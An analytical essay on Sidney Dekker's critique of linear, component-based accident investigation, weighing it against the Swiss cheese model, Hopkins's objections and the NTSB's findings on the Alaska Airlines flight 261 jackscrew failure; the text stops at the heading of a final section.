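# Dekker's critique of the Newtonian-Cartesian view of accidents

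## The accident models Dekker criticises and the assumptions he finds in them

When an airliner crashes or an oil rig burns, investigators usually take the system apart, look for the piece that failed and trace a chain of causes back to it. The safety scientist Sidney Dekker calls this the Newtonian-Cartesian view of accidents, after Isaac Newton, whose mechanics described the world as bodies moving under fixed laws, and René Descartes, who held that we understand a difficult thing by dividing it into parts. Dekker grants that this way of thinking has driven technological development since the scientific revolution. He objects to applying it to sociotechnical systems, which combine technology with the people, organisations and rules involved in building, running and regulating it. An airliner in service is one such system, because its safety depends on the airline, the mechanics, the manufacturer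 and the regulator's committees as well as on the machine.

Dekker's background was in aviation human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together in flight. In 2004, while at the Linköping Institute of Technology in Sweden, he argued in *Why we need new accident models* that his field described accidents in mechanical terms such as trajectories, triggers and domino-like collapses. He thought these terms suited very safe industries badly, since their remaining accidents tended to come from what he called drift into failure, a slow movement toward disaster through ordinary decisions. In his summary of his 2011 book, *Drift into Failure*, Dekker writes that people can now build oil rigs, aircraft jackscrews and complex financial products whose properties they understand in isolation, but that the connections between such things multiply once they are out in a competitive, regulated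 society. Analyses of their breakdowns, he writes, remain "depressingly linear, depressingly componential". The book uses complexity theory, the study of systems whose behaviour arises from the interaction of many parts, to explain such failures and to find ways of managing drift.

By 2011 Dekker had moved to Griffith University in Australia. That year he also published a shorter, more philosophical version of the argument with two complexity theorists from Stellenbosch University, the philosopher Paul Cilliers and the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) sets out the assumptions one by one.

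### Dominoes, Swiss cheese and normal accidents

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and first published his textbook on industrial accidents in 1931, pictured an injury as the last in a row of five dominoes, each knocking over the next. The first is a person's ancestry and social surroundings, followed by a personal fault such as recklessness, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. A factory manager can do little about a worker's upbringing, but can prevent the accident and injury by removing the unsafe act or hazard.

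The same reasoning is still used in aviation, where it is called the "accident chain". The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of an aircraft that takes longer than expected to slow down after landing because of an equipment malfunction, unexpected weather and a crew that has lost track of the situation. This could be catastrophic at an airport with a runway of the minimum length and water at the end. Removing one link in the chain would reduce or eliminate the consequences.

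James Reason, a British psychologist, replaced the row of dominoes with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as an alarm, a procedure or a second person's check, and each has holes. One slice usually stops what another lets through, which is the idea behind defence in depth, the use of several safeguards against the same danger. An accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, from latent conditions, which are existing weaknesses in the system that help cause those acts. A nurse giving the wrong drug is an active failure, while near-identical drug boxes or a rota that leaves the ward short of staff are latent conditions. Reason wanted to move attention away from the individual nearest the accident, and *It is time to talk about people*, a paper on healthcare, praises the model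 for presenting people as vulnerable rather than inherently faulty.

Dekker nevertheless classifies Reason's model as Newtonian-Cartesian, which Reason's defenders reject. His test case in 2004 was Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that fell into the Pacific in 2000 after the trim system in its tail broke. The slices would be the regulator, the manufacturer, the airline, the maintenance facility and the technician, and Dekker agreed that an analyst could find a hole in every one. He objected that the model is static because it locates the holes after the crash and leaves out the process that made them.

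Investigators have also turned Reason's scheme into a tool, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the errors behind an accident into levels from the operator's unsafe acts up to the organisation. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which applies the system to airline accidents, starts from estimates that human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents. Dekker and his co-authors cite the system as an example of a tool that encourages linear reasoning.

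Dekker's view is closer to that of the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Perrow identified two properties of dangerous technologies. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures that would do little harm alone will eventually combine into a disaster. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. His theory is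 hard to reconcile with defence in depth, because every added safeguard also adds connections, and Dekker and colleagues use this point to argue against looking only at parts.

### Five assumptions

Descartes supplies the principle, which philosophers call reductionism, that a whole works or fails because its parts work or fail. An investigator who thinks this way looks for a broken part, which may be a person or a piece of equipment. Dekker and his co-authors see this habit in methods from air traffic control that split "human error" into failures of perception, attention or memory, and in courts that separate one or two people's acts from everything else that was happening. They also see it in BP's report on its own Deepwater Horizon accident, the 2010 blowout that spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP used the model of successive defences to explain the disaster, and critics suspected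 the company of trying to shift liability onto the other firms that had worked on the well and the platform.

Their best-known example is Trans World Airlines flight 800 (the paper misprints the number as 200), a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent years on the wreckage. Its investigators spoke of searching for the "eureka part", the one broken component that everybody would recognise as the origin of the crash and that could explain the loss of the whole aircraft. Dekker and colleagues, relying on a 1998 book by the journalist William Langewiesche, write that nobody ever found it. The NTSB completed its final report two years after that book. It attributed the crash to an explosion of fuel vapour in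 the centre wing tank. It judged a short circuit outside the tank to be the most likely source of ignition, but it could not be certain, and it did not identify any single component as the cause.

The paper takes from Newton the idea that every effect has a definite cause and that the two match in size, much as action and reaction do in his third law of motion. The belief that everything has a cause is far older. *Safer Systems*, a paper on safety training, traces it to the Greek philosopher Leucippus and describes the working rule that safety professionals draw from it, which is to find the causes of unsafe performance in order to eliminate them. If a large effect needs a large cause, then a terrible accident points to a terrible mistake, and people judge the same act more harshly when its results are worse. Psychologists call this outcome bias. For example, most people would judge a driver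 who glances at a phone for two seconds more harshly if a cyclist was in the way, even though the driver did the same thing in both cases.

An agency that cannot produce a cause also begins to look incompetent. Jim Hall, who chaired the NTSB during the flight 800 investigation, said that "the credibility of this agency" and of the government's ability to run an investigation was at stake. Dekker and colleagues quote this as a sign of how far people equate a proper inquiry with finding a definite cause.

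Under Newton's laws, someone who knew the position and momentum of every body in a system, and the forces acting on them, could also in principle calculate the system's whole future. Applied to accidents, this suggests that anyone who puts in enough effort can foresee harm, so a person who failed to foresee it either did not know the rules or did not try. The paper finds this reasoning in the law of negligence, where the test is whether someone took reasonable care to avoid acts that "can reasonably be foreseen" to be likely to cause harm. In traffic law, a more everyday example, a typical rule requires motorists to choose a speed at which they can stop before hitting an obstacle, and to stay aware of any circumstances that affect the choice. Under such a rule, any collision shows that the speed was too high, so the driver is always in the wrong.

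Newton's laws also apply backward in time, so one can calculate any past state of a Newtonian system from its present state. According to the paper, this is why investigators are confident that they can start from the outcome and "reconstruct" the events before it, as though the complete sequence were there to be uncovered. If a reconstruction falls short, they assume they need a better method. The trace also tends to stop at a person. An investigator can treat a manager's decision as an event in the chain but will have trouble naming the one event that caused it, so the decision becomes the "root cause".

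The last assumption is that one true account of the accident exists. Dekker and his colleagues connect it with Newton's religious picture of science, in which God made an orderly world, hid its laws and left people to discover them. On this view, each new fact brings the investigator's account closer to what happened, until ideally the two match. Governments set up official inquiries on a similar assumption. Manufacturers, operators, unions and professional associations may all contribute, in the hope that their partial views will add up to an objective one. Dekker and his colleagues note, however, that an inquiry can silence or sideline dissenters. Other parties often wait for the official report before they take a position or act in public.

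Investigators seldom state these assumptions, because they look like common sense and the institutions around investigators give little reason to question them. Their mandate is to find the probable cause. Their databases and error-analysis tools direct them to malfunctioning components, and the organisation that had the accident needs something to fix. If this fails to satisfy the public demand for accountability, a court may pursue an individual, which the paper describes as another search for a broken part.

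### How often investigators blame people

Dekker and his co-authors cite a 2009 article by Richard Holden in the magazine *Professional Safety* as evidence that single-cause explanations still prevail. Holden looked at investigated US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006 and found that investigators had largely blamed the flight crew for 96% of them. In 81%, investigators named no cause other than people. "Crew failure" or a similar term appeared in 74% of the probable causes, and investigators listed the violation of written guidance as a cause or contributing factor in a third of all cases. Dekker and his co-authors don't say how many accidents Holden studied or how he selected them, and percentages like these could come from as few as 27 accidents.

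Holloway and Johnson's count of causes in the NTSB's most thorough investigations gives a different impression. For *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, they reviewed 114 full reports from 1996 to 2004, covering aviation, rail, road, sea, pipelines and hazardous materials, and excluded the agency's shorter accident briefs. Each man separately classified every probable cause and contributing factor. Failures by companies or regulators made up about half of all the causes and appeared in 77% of the reports by one man's count and 83% by the other's. Failures by individuals appeared in 59% and 67%. They counted maintenance errors as individual failures to avoid inflating the organisational share.

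Aviation reports were the least favourable to individuals. Of the 30 reports, about 70% cited an individual and 63% an organisation, and nine cited individuals without any organisational cause. That 30% is well below Holden's 81%, though the two studies cover different years and may classify causes differently. The historian of science Galison, in *An Accident of History* (2000), found a further tension in crash reports between a drive to end the explanation with human factors and an equally strong drive to end it with the technology.

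Some investigators now reject the older language. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said of the 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence", according to Australian Aviation's *Washington mid-air collision was ‘100% preventable’, NTSB says*. She pointed instead to a helicopter route that left at most 75 feet of vertical separation from airliners.

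Dekker's criticism applies even when investigators do not blame individuals. In 2004 he illustrated "Newtonian-Cartesian logic" with the NTSB's report on Alaska Airlines 261, whose findings included deficiencies in the airline's maintenance programme and shortcomings in the regulator's oversight. For Dekker, investigators can treat a maintenance programme or a regulator as the broken component as easily as they can a pilot. He accepted that the faults were real, at least in hindsight, and that finding them gave people something to repair, but he wanted to know why nobody had seen them as faults at the time.

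## The argument from complexity, and the objection that causes can still be found

### The airliner and the airline

Dekker and colleagues call a jet airliner complicated because engineers can in principle describe it completely from its parts, even if no single person understands all of it. Mechanics can take it apart and put it together again. Dekker and colleagues call the airliner complex once an airline puts it into service. Its safety then also depends on how tired the crew are, whether a first officer feels able to contradict a captain, how well pilots and controllers share a language, and how far mechanics have moved away from written procedure. No engineering specification covers these influences, and they keep changing. The people involved respond to what they can see from their own positions, and none of them can know the full effects of their actions.

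Cooper (2024), in *Rule-6 tames complexity*, disputes that organisations are complex in this sense. He uses six criteria from the physicist Michel Baranger, the last of which is an interplay between cooperation and competition at different levels of a system. Cooper could not think of any management or production system inside an organisation that met all six, so he concludes that organisations are complicated systems in complex surroundings, and that accidents therefore remain foreseeable. But his own illustrations weaken his case, because his example of the sixth criterion is the conflict between productivity and safety within operations, with BP's Deepwater Horizon as the classic case. He also tightens the first criterion as he goes, from a system with many parts that interact nonlinearly to one that nobody governs or controls, which hardly any company would meet.

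### Emergence and the Black Hawk shootdown

Dekker and colleagues describe accidents in complex systems as emergent properties, which come from the interaction of the parts and exist in none of them alone. A traffic jam, for example, can form on a busy motorway without a crash or a breakdown, because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. Inspecting the cars would not explain it. Similarly, they write, an organisation can have an accident while everything looks normal and everybody follows the local rules.

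The main case Dekker and his co-authors use is the shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994 (they give the year as 1993). The pilots of two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and all 26 people aboard died. Scott Snook, an army officer who later studied the accident, began each review of it angry at the pilots and at the controllers in a radar aircraft who had not intervened. He finished each one "sympathetic and unnerved", wondering what could explain the deaths if nobody had done anything wrong. Dekker and his co-authors conclude that "bad effects can happen with no causes".

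Snook's book, *Friendly Fire* (2000), does not support this conclusion. Snook explains links in a causal chain at the individual, group and organisational levels, and completes the explanation with the gradual separation of practice from written procedure. Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004), in *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, made their own causal analysis from the summary of the official investigation and compared it with Snook's. Dekker and colleagues also define emergence in a way that rules out uncaused accidents, because they say that the behaviour of the whole results only from the activities of the parts as these affect one another and respond to their surroundings. They can still claim that an accident may happen when no part has broken, and the Black Hawk case is reasonable evidence for that.

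### Small changes and long histories

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 because foam from its external tank had damaged a wing during launch. Dekker and colleagues describe how NASA, short of money and under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue instead of a flight safety risk. Staff could clear maintenance issues through a simpler process, which got the shuttle ready to fly again sooner. This was one decision among tens of thousands, and it may have been rational given what people knew. Dekker and colleagues argue that because a small change in a complex system can make an enormous difference later, nobody can judge how bad a decision was from how bad its consequences were.

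The warning about consequences is sound, but Columbia is a weak example of a danger too small to notice. NASA knew about the foam and had a procedure for assessing it. It reclassified the strikes, which moved them out of the more demanding process for flight safety risks. Readers can see why that could be dangerous without knowing any complexity theory.

A complex system also keeps changing, partly because of the accident itself, so the organisation investigators examine is no longer the one that had the accident. Many decisions depended on unwritten routines and passing remarks that left no trace. Dekker and his co-authors conclude that nobody can fully reconstruct the conditions behind an accident, and that an investigator who presents a sequence of "events" has constructed a story by choosing them.

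Dekker and colleagues use the crash of Singapore Airlines flight 006 to show how far back the explanation of an accident can go. In October 2000 the crew tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei in very bad weather, and 83 people died. An important taxiway light had burnt out, and an investigator could stop there. Dekker and colleagues instead ask why international rules on airport lighting did not bind Taiwan. The rules come from a United Nations agency, and Taiwan is outside the United Nations because of its unresolved conflict with China, so their account reaches back to the Chinese civil war. But they do not show that membership would have made a difference. Bulbs also burn out at airports in member countries, and a government can follow rules that do not bind it. Deciding whether this history belongs in the explanation requires asking what would have happened without it, which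 is a question about causes.

### Advice to investigators, and blame

Dekker and colleagues end with four recommendations. Investigators should gather as much information as possible, while accepting that they will never have all of it. They should stop looking for one true story and value differences between people's accounts, without assuming that one person is right and another wrong. Before they publish a finding or recommendation, they should consider as many of its possible consequences as they can. They should also make sure they can revise any conclusion that turns out to be flawed, even though some of its effects may be permanent. For example, a pilot who is wrongly blamed in a report may never fly again, even if investigators later correct it.

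The same reasoning leads them to reject most individual blame. They argue that if an everyday decision has a complex and probably unforeseeable relationship to a disaster, it is unfair to single that decision out afterwards, especially in a criminal court. The Air Force did single people out after the Black Hawk shootdown. It court-martialled one officer, who was acquitted, and sent ten others letters ranging from counselling to reprimand, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress.

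In *Complexity for complexity*, Ale and Slater (2023) warn that investigators who examine the whole system tend to reach soft conclusions that let everybody off and usually change nothing. They are less worried about frontline workers than about managers, who have an easier time when the blame falls on an organisation or a piece of equipment. They do not count how often this happens, but it is a real problem for Dekker and his co-authors, because their argument protects the manager who reclassified a risk as much as the technician who missed a crack.

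### An illustration with numbers

A short calculation can illustrate how prediction and reconstruction might fail in a system where every step has a definite cause, though it is not a model of any accident. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. The table compares this run with one that starts from 0.3000001.

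| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.3000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.877 |
| 23 | 0.863 | 0.075 |

On average, the gap between the runs roughly doubles with each step until it is as large as the values themselves. After about 25 steps the values are unrelated. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

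Working backward from the present value fails for a different reason. The value 0.84 could have come from 0.3 or 0.7, and each of those also has two possible predecessors. Twenty-five steps back, there are more than 33 million possible starting points, and the present value is not enough to identify the right one.

Suppose, however, that somebody had noted at each step whether x was above or below one half. One could then pick the correct predecessor every time. Small errors also tend to shrink when one runs the rule backward, so one could recover the starting value very accurately. Accident investigators have something like these notes in flight recorders, maintenance logs and interviews. Reconstruction is therefore more promising than prediction, at least where records exist. Records are thinnest for the unwritten routines and spoken hints that Dekker and colleagues consider important.

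### Hopkins's objections

Dekker's ideas belong to a wider movement that he named the "new view" of human error. In *The 'new view' of human error*, Le Coze (2022) traces it to Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who developed cognitive systems engineering in the 1980s and 1990s. Dekker turned their ideas into the new view in the early 2000s, and soon afterwards began to criticise James Reason, the author of the Swiss cheese model, more radically than they had. The movement has appealed strongly to practitioners but divided researchers. Le Coze finds three versions of the new view in Dekker's work alone, so an objection to one of his books may not apply to another.

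In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends the Swiss cheese model against Dekker's 2015 book *Safety Differently*. Much of what he attacks also appears in the 2011 paper. Dekker takes Newton's third law to mean that "for each effect there must be an equal cause". Hopkins replies that this misreads the law. When someone fires a gun, the trigger pushes back on the finger as hard as the finger pushes on the trigger, but the law does not compare either force with the death of the person the bullet hits, so a banal cause can lead to a catastrophe without contradicting Newton.

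One can also object that sensitive dependence on starting conditions, which Dekker and colleagues present as a departure from Newtonian thinking, arises within Newtonian mechanics. The mathematician Henri Poincaré found it around 1890 while studying three bodies that attract one another under Newton's law of gravity. A pendulum hung from the end of another pendulum has the same sensitivity.

Hopkins's more important objection concerns what investigators mean by a cause. A sufficient cause guarantees the outcome, while a but-for cause is a condition without which the accident would not have happened, even if that condition was not enough to produce it. Analysts using Why-Because Analysis, a method Peter Ladkin's group works on at Bielefeld University, test for both. They ask whether the effect could have occurred without a given factor, and then whether it necessarily occurs when all the listed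 factors are present.

Dekker questions the value of looking back at accidents because the past does not entirely determine the future. Hopkins argues that this confuses the two kinds of cause. Users of the Swiss cheese model look for barriers that failed, and each failure is a but-for cause because the accident would not have happened had that barrier worked. An investigator can establish this without predicting anything. The numerical example supports Hopkins's argument. Changing the seventh decimal place of the starting value completely changes the result at step 23, and anyone can check this afterwards, even though a slightly less precise measurement would have made the result impossible to forecast.

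But in a system like the one in this example, almost any small difference is a but-for cause, and Hopkins accepts that every accident has infinitely many such causes. A worker who had stayed at home would not have been hurt at work, but knowing this is of little use. Hopkins recommends concentrating on the causes that someone can control. This rule is sensible, but it is also a choice that depends on the investigator's purpose, as Dekker and his co-authors maintain.

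Prevention requires predicting only that removing a cause will make similar accidents less likely. Dekker and colleagues can hardly object to this, since they accept that decision makers can assess probabilities, though not certainties. A guard on a circular saw prevents many injuries that nobody could have predicted individually. The benefit of one safeguard among several is harder to judge because, as Hopkins concedes in a footnote, barriers often depend on one another and the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail.

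Dekker also links the Swiss cheese model to Descartes's separation of mind and matter. In his view, an investigator who finds no mechanical fault blames human error and looks no further. Hopkins points out that Reason's model directs investigators to look for the causes of an error, such as poor lighting that led an operator to misread a dial. The model's history supports Hopkins. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) show in *Good and bad reasons* that Reason published several versions, including one from 1995 with feedback between parts of the organisation, and that his critics address only the simplified picture he drew for doctors in 2000.

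But people do not always use the model as its author intended. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a questionnaire study of health professionals who said they were comfortable with the picture. Only 30% of them identified an active error as one of the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze also quote a 2004 warning from transport researchers that investigations based on the model can become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders", meaning a search for guilty people further up the organisation.

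The last dispute is about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened. Hopkins agrees that this can distort a court's judgement of negligence. For prevention, however, he considers hindsight an advantage, because it shows investigators what the people involved could not see and helps explain why they acted as they did. Ale and Slater go further and say that in almost every incident report they know, someone had reported the danger beforehand and others had dismissed it. They cite the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people and spread mainly because of flammable cladding, and list several earlier fires that spread the same way.

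To judge how damning a dismissed warning is, one also needs to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident. Ale and Slater insist on this kind of comparison for human error but do not make it for warnings. Grenfell is still a strong case because the earlier fires had already shown what could happen.

### Newtonian thinking as a habit

Dekker's best reply is that "Newtonian" describes a habit of institutions, not a theory of physics. Agencies' mandates and databases, and the demand for something to fix, push investigators toward finding a broken part, regardless of Newton's third law. This answers the objections about the third law and sensitive dependence, but a claim about habits can be established only with evidence of what investigators do, which chaos theory cannot supply. Holden's figures on how often investigators blame flight crews, which Dekker and colleagues cite,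 are such evidence, though they cover only aviation.

Hopkins's argument about but-for causes still holds after the reply, because it is about what an investigation can achieve and does not depend on the history of physics. His point about human error is a sound defence of Reason, though not of everyone who uses Reason's model. His defence of hindsight also holds, but a prosecutor or an employer may use a report to assign blame even if an agency wrote it for prevention.

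### Whether one account can be better than another

Dekker and colleagues write that complexity offers "no procedure for deciding which narrative is correct". They also deny that all descriptions are equally good, and they call some accounts richer. The two positions are compatible if "richer" means more useful for a purpose. A road map and a geological map of the same valley leave out different things, and a driver can prefer the road map without calling the geological map false.

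Accounts of accidents can also contradict each other on matters of fact, and investigators have procedures for settling those. For example, any account that dates the Black Hawk shootdown to 1993 is wrong, whatever its perspective. Dekker and his co-authors list the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand DC-10 into Mount Erebus in Antarctica among the accidents that gained from an alternative account. The official accident report blamed the crew, but a judge later found that the airline had changed the route in the navigation computer without telling them. His account was richer, but it mattered because the route had in fact changed.

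The authors rely on such a standard themselves. They praise the alternative accounts for better acknowledging the complexity of the events, which implies comparing those accounts with the events, and they ask investigators to revise flawed conclusions. They would do better to claim only that the facts do not dictate which causes to emphasise. Reason, whom Dekker treats as representing the old view, accepted this narrower claim. Larouzee and Le Coze quote him as saying that there is "no single 'right' view of accidents" and that practical usefulness matters more.

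Why-Because Analysis offers a way to test how much agreement is possible. In *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, Ladkin (2005) describes the claim that the method is objective, meaning that different groups who use it will reach more or less the same causal conclusions. He says this claim has to be checked by comparing the groups' diagrams, and he allows for differences in how they understand the list of facts. An investigator of the Taipei crash would still have to decide whether that list begins with the burnt-out light or with the Chinese civil war.

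## How organisations drift into failure, and whether drift can be seen in time

Dekker's own explanation for accidents in very safe industries is drift. An organisation makes adjustments over many years that each look reasonable, and ends up operating with much less safety margin than anybody intended. Dekker took much of this idea from Jens Rasmussen and Diane Vaughan.

### Rasmussen's boundaries and the Challenger launch

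Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, pictured work as taking place between three boundaries. An organisation goes out of business if it crosses the economic boundary, overloads its staff or machines if it crosses the workload boundary, and has an accident if it crosses the safety boundary. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy while staff look for ways to save effort, and both tend to move work toward the safety boundary. People feel costs and fatigue every day, but they may not learn where the safety boundary lies until they cross it. Dekker adopted this picture in 2004, quoting Rasmussen and his co-author Inge Svedung on the "systematic migration of organizational behavior toward accidents" in competitive industries.

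Vaughan, an American sociologist, explained why people approaching the safety boundary may not feel alarmed. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals were supposed to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. They analysed the problem, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next damaged seal easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a safety norm comes to be accepted as normal because nothing bad has followed. She concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's rules, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule.

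### The five features

*Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists five features that together may characterise drift. One is scarcity and competition, which put organisations under pressure they can escape only by leaving the business. This pressure has a strong effect because savings are much easier to measure than lost safety. An airline knows how many working hours it saves by greasing a part less often, but has no comparable figure for the safety margin it has given up.

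The organisation then moves in small steps, because people compare each change with current practice rather than with the original standard. Dekker relies on local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and pressures at the time. A supervisor who has seen no trouble at 1,000 hours has some reason to try 1,200, and the next supervisor starts from 1,200.

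Dekker's third feature is sensitivity to early conditions, including choices made when a system was new. For example, the Douglas DC-8 airliner had two jackscrews, the long screws that adjust the angle of the tail. Douglas gave the later DC-9 only one, with a tube inside it as a backup.

Dekker calls technology unruly when its behaviour in use stays uncertain even when engineers understand its parts. He gives the example of the Gaussian copula, a formula that David Li published in 2000. It expressed the connection between two pools of mortgages as a single number, which financial firms used to estimate how likely the pools were to default together. The formula worked well in isolation, but so many firms relied on it to trade that they changed the market it described. When house prices stopped rising, large numbers of mortgages failed at once.

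The last feature is the protective structure, Dekker's term for the regulators, committees and internal checks meant to keep an organisation safe. These bodies also have limited money and staff. Over time they can adopt the organisation's idea of what is normal, and their approval can then make a risky change look safe.

### The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines flight 261

The MD-80 that crashed off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, had a single jackscrew, a design carried over from the DC-9. The screw turned inside a nut made of softer metal so that the nut would wear out first, and grease slowed the wear. By the time of the accident, the nut's threads had lost about 90% of their thickness. The rest tore off in flight, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

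The table shows the longest time allowed between greasings of the jackscrew, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003).

| Date | Interval in flight hours | Ratio to previous interval | Ratio to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 (Douglas's specification) | 300–350 | | |
| March 1985 (Alaska) | 700 | 2.0–2.3 | 2.0–2.3 |
| March 1987 | 500 | 0.7 | 1.4–1.7 |
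| July 1988 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.9–3.3 |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 3.4–4.0 |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 4.6–5.3 |
| July 1996 | about 2,550 (8 months) | 1.6 | 7.3–8.5 |

Dekker gives almost the same history in his 2004 paper, but he writes that the interval rose to 1,000 hours in 1987. Alaska actually shortened the interval that year, when it rescheduled its routine checks, and doubled it in 1988. The interval therefore changed less smoothly than he suggests, and it is hard to call the doubling a small step.

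Douglas had already relaxed the greasing interval to between 600 and 900 hours in its planning documents for airlines, so Alaska stayed within the recommendation until 1988, when it exceeded the upper limit. In September 1991 the manufacturer, by then called McDonnell Douglas, wrote to remind airlines of its 600-hour recommendation after one operator had reported a badly worn nut. The NTSB confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department had received the letter. The MD-80 operators that answered the manufacturer's survey were greasing every 804 hours on average. Alaska was greasing every 1,200 hours and extended the interval to 1,600 in 1994. Investigators could not establish how, or whether, the airline had justified its extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994.

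In 1996 the manufacturer's recommended interval rose to 3,600 hours. An industry committee chaired by an official from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had moved the greasing into a large package of maintenance tasks without analysing each task separately. The committee did not consider the earlier limit of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know about the change. Alaska then presented the new figure to its FAA inspector, who accepted an interval of eight months, or about 2,550 hours, which looked cautious compared with 3,600. In the Alaska case, this is the best evidence for Dekker's claim about protective structures, because the people responsible for checking the interval had supplied the reason for extending it.

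Airlines had a second safeguard, a check that measured the slack between screw and nut. Douglas introduced it after early DC-9 jackscrews wore about six times as fast as those on the DC-8. Alaska performed the check every 5,000 hours in 1985, about every 6,400 by 1988 and about every 9,550 from 1996. Nobody explicitly chose much of the last increase, which was about 50%. The airline extended the interval from 26 months to 30, or 15%, but its aircraft were also flying more hours per month. The manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or about 7,000 hours, whichever came first, and Alaska had no limit in hours. To justify the change, Alaska had reviewed the maintenance histories of five of its roughly 40 aircraft, without considering the slack check separately.

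Mechanics last checked the accident aircraft's jackscrew in September 1997. They measured 0.040 inches of slack, exactly the maximum, and an inspector wrote an instruction to replace the nut. Three days later a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the instruction because the measurement was within the limit, and ordered a second check, which gave 0.033 inches five times in a row. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 more hours without another check. If Alaska had kept to the manufacturer's limit on hours between checks, mechanics would have checked the jackscrew again at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

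### The NTSB's explanation and Dekker's

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the nut's threads, which had worn out because Alaska had not greased them enough. It listed both extended intervals, the FAA's approval of them and the lack of a backup for the nut as contributing factors, so its explanation included the drift. It also criticised the reasoning behind the extensions, writing that airlines should not generally treat an absence of past problems as a reason to do a critical task less often.

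According to Dekker, nobody saw these deficiencies beforehand partly because mechanics did not have to record the slack measurements, so there was no trend to notice. Mechanics greased the jackscrew through panels barely big enough for a hand, sometimes at night and in the rain from the basket of a lift truck. They had no reason to report conditions they met every time. The meaning of "overdue" also changed, so that a slack check 9,000 hours after the previous one would have been very late in 1985 but was on schedule in 1996. Dekker's most useful addition to the official account is this explanation of why an incident-reporting system might have missed the problem.

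Dekker gives too little weight to the greasing itself. The NTSB found that grease generally remained effective for the full eight months across Alaska's MD-80 fleet. Only three of the 34 aircraft had excessive wear, which the NTSB blamed on missed or badly done greasing. The accident aircraft was due to have been greased four months before the crash, yet investigators found dried residue instead of fresh grease. The mechanic responsible thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, estimated four and a half. The long interval made such a failure more dangerous because the next greasing was further away. The crash required both a badly done job and a gradual loss of margin, and an investigator can treat both as but-for causes.

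Dekker also writes of the checks for slack that "No rules were violated, no laws broken". This fairly describes how the intervals between checks grew, since the regulator accepted the changes, but not the airline's maintenance in general. Alaska had switched to a different grease without the signatures its own procedures required, and FAA inspectors found after the crash that staff were not following company procedures. The NTSB could not connect most of these failings to the accident, but they make "normal people doing normal work" a generous summary.

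Dekker's complaint about the NTSB's remedy is weaker still. He writes that, after 250 pages showing that maintenance had failed to protect the aircraft, the agency recommended more maintenance. But the NTSB asked the FAA to require a backup for the jackscrew if one was practicable, and it accepted relying on maintenance alone only where no practicable alternative design exists. One manufacturer outside aviation already fitted a second nut that takes the load if the first fails.

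### Safeguards that weaken together

Defence in depth works best when barriers fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation has four independent barriers and each fails 1 time in 10. All four fail together 1 time in 10,000. If pressure to save money weakens every barrier until it fails 1 time in 2, all four fail together 1 time in 16, which is 625 times as often. Weakening only one barrier by that much would make a complete failure five times as likely.

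Average failure rates can hide the risk that barriers will fail together. Suppose the four barriers are under pressure a tenth of the time and sound the rest of the time. Each fails 14% of the time on average, so an analyst who assumed independence would expect all four to fail together about 1 time in 2,600. The correct figure is about 1 in 158, because nearly all joint failures happen under pressure. Dekker makes a similar point about mortgages with a saying from finance, "in a crisis, all correlations go to 1".

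At Alaska Airlines, greasing was supposed to prevent wear and the slack check to catch it. The airline lengthened the intervals between both tasks over the same years, and the NTSB noted that each extension made the other more dangerous. Safety engineers call this kind of shared weakness a common-cause failure and can analyse it without complexity theory. Dekker's contribution is to look for the shared weakness in budgets and approvals as well as in equipment.

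### Dekker's remedies

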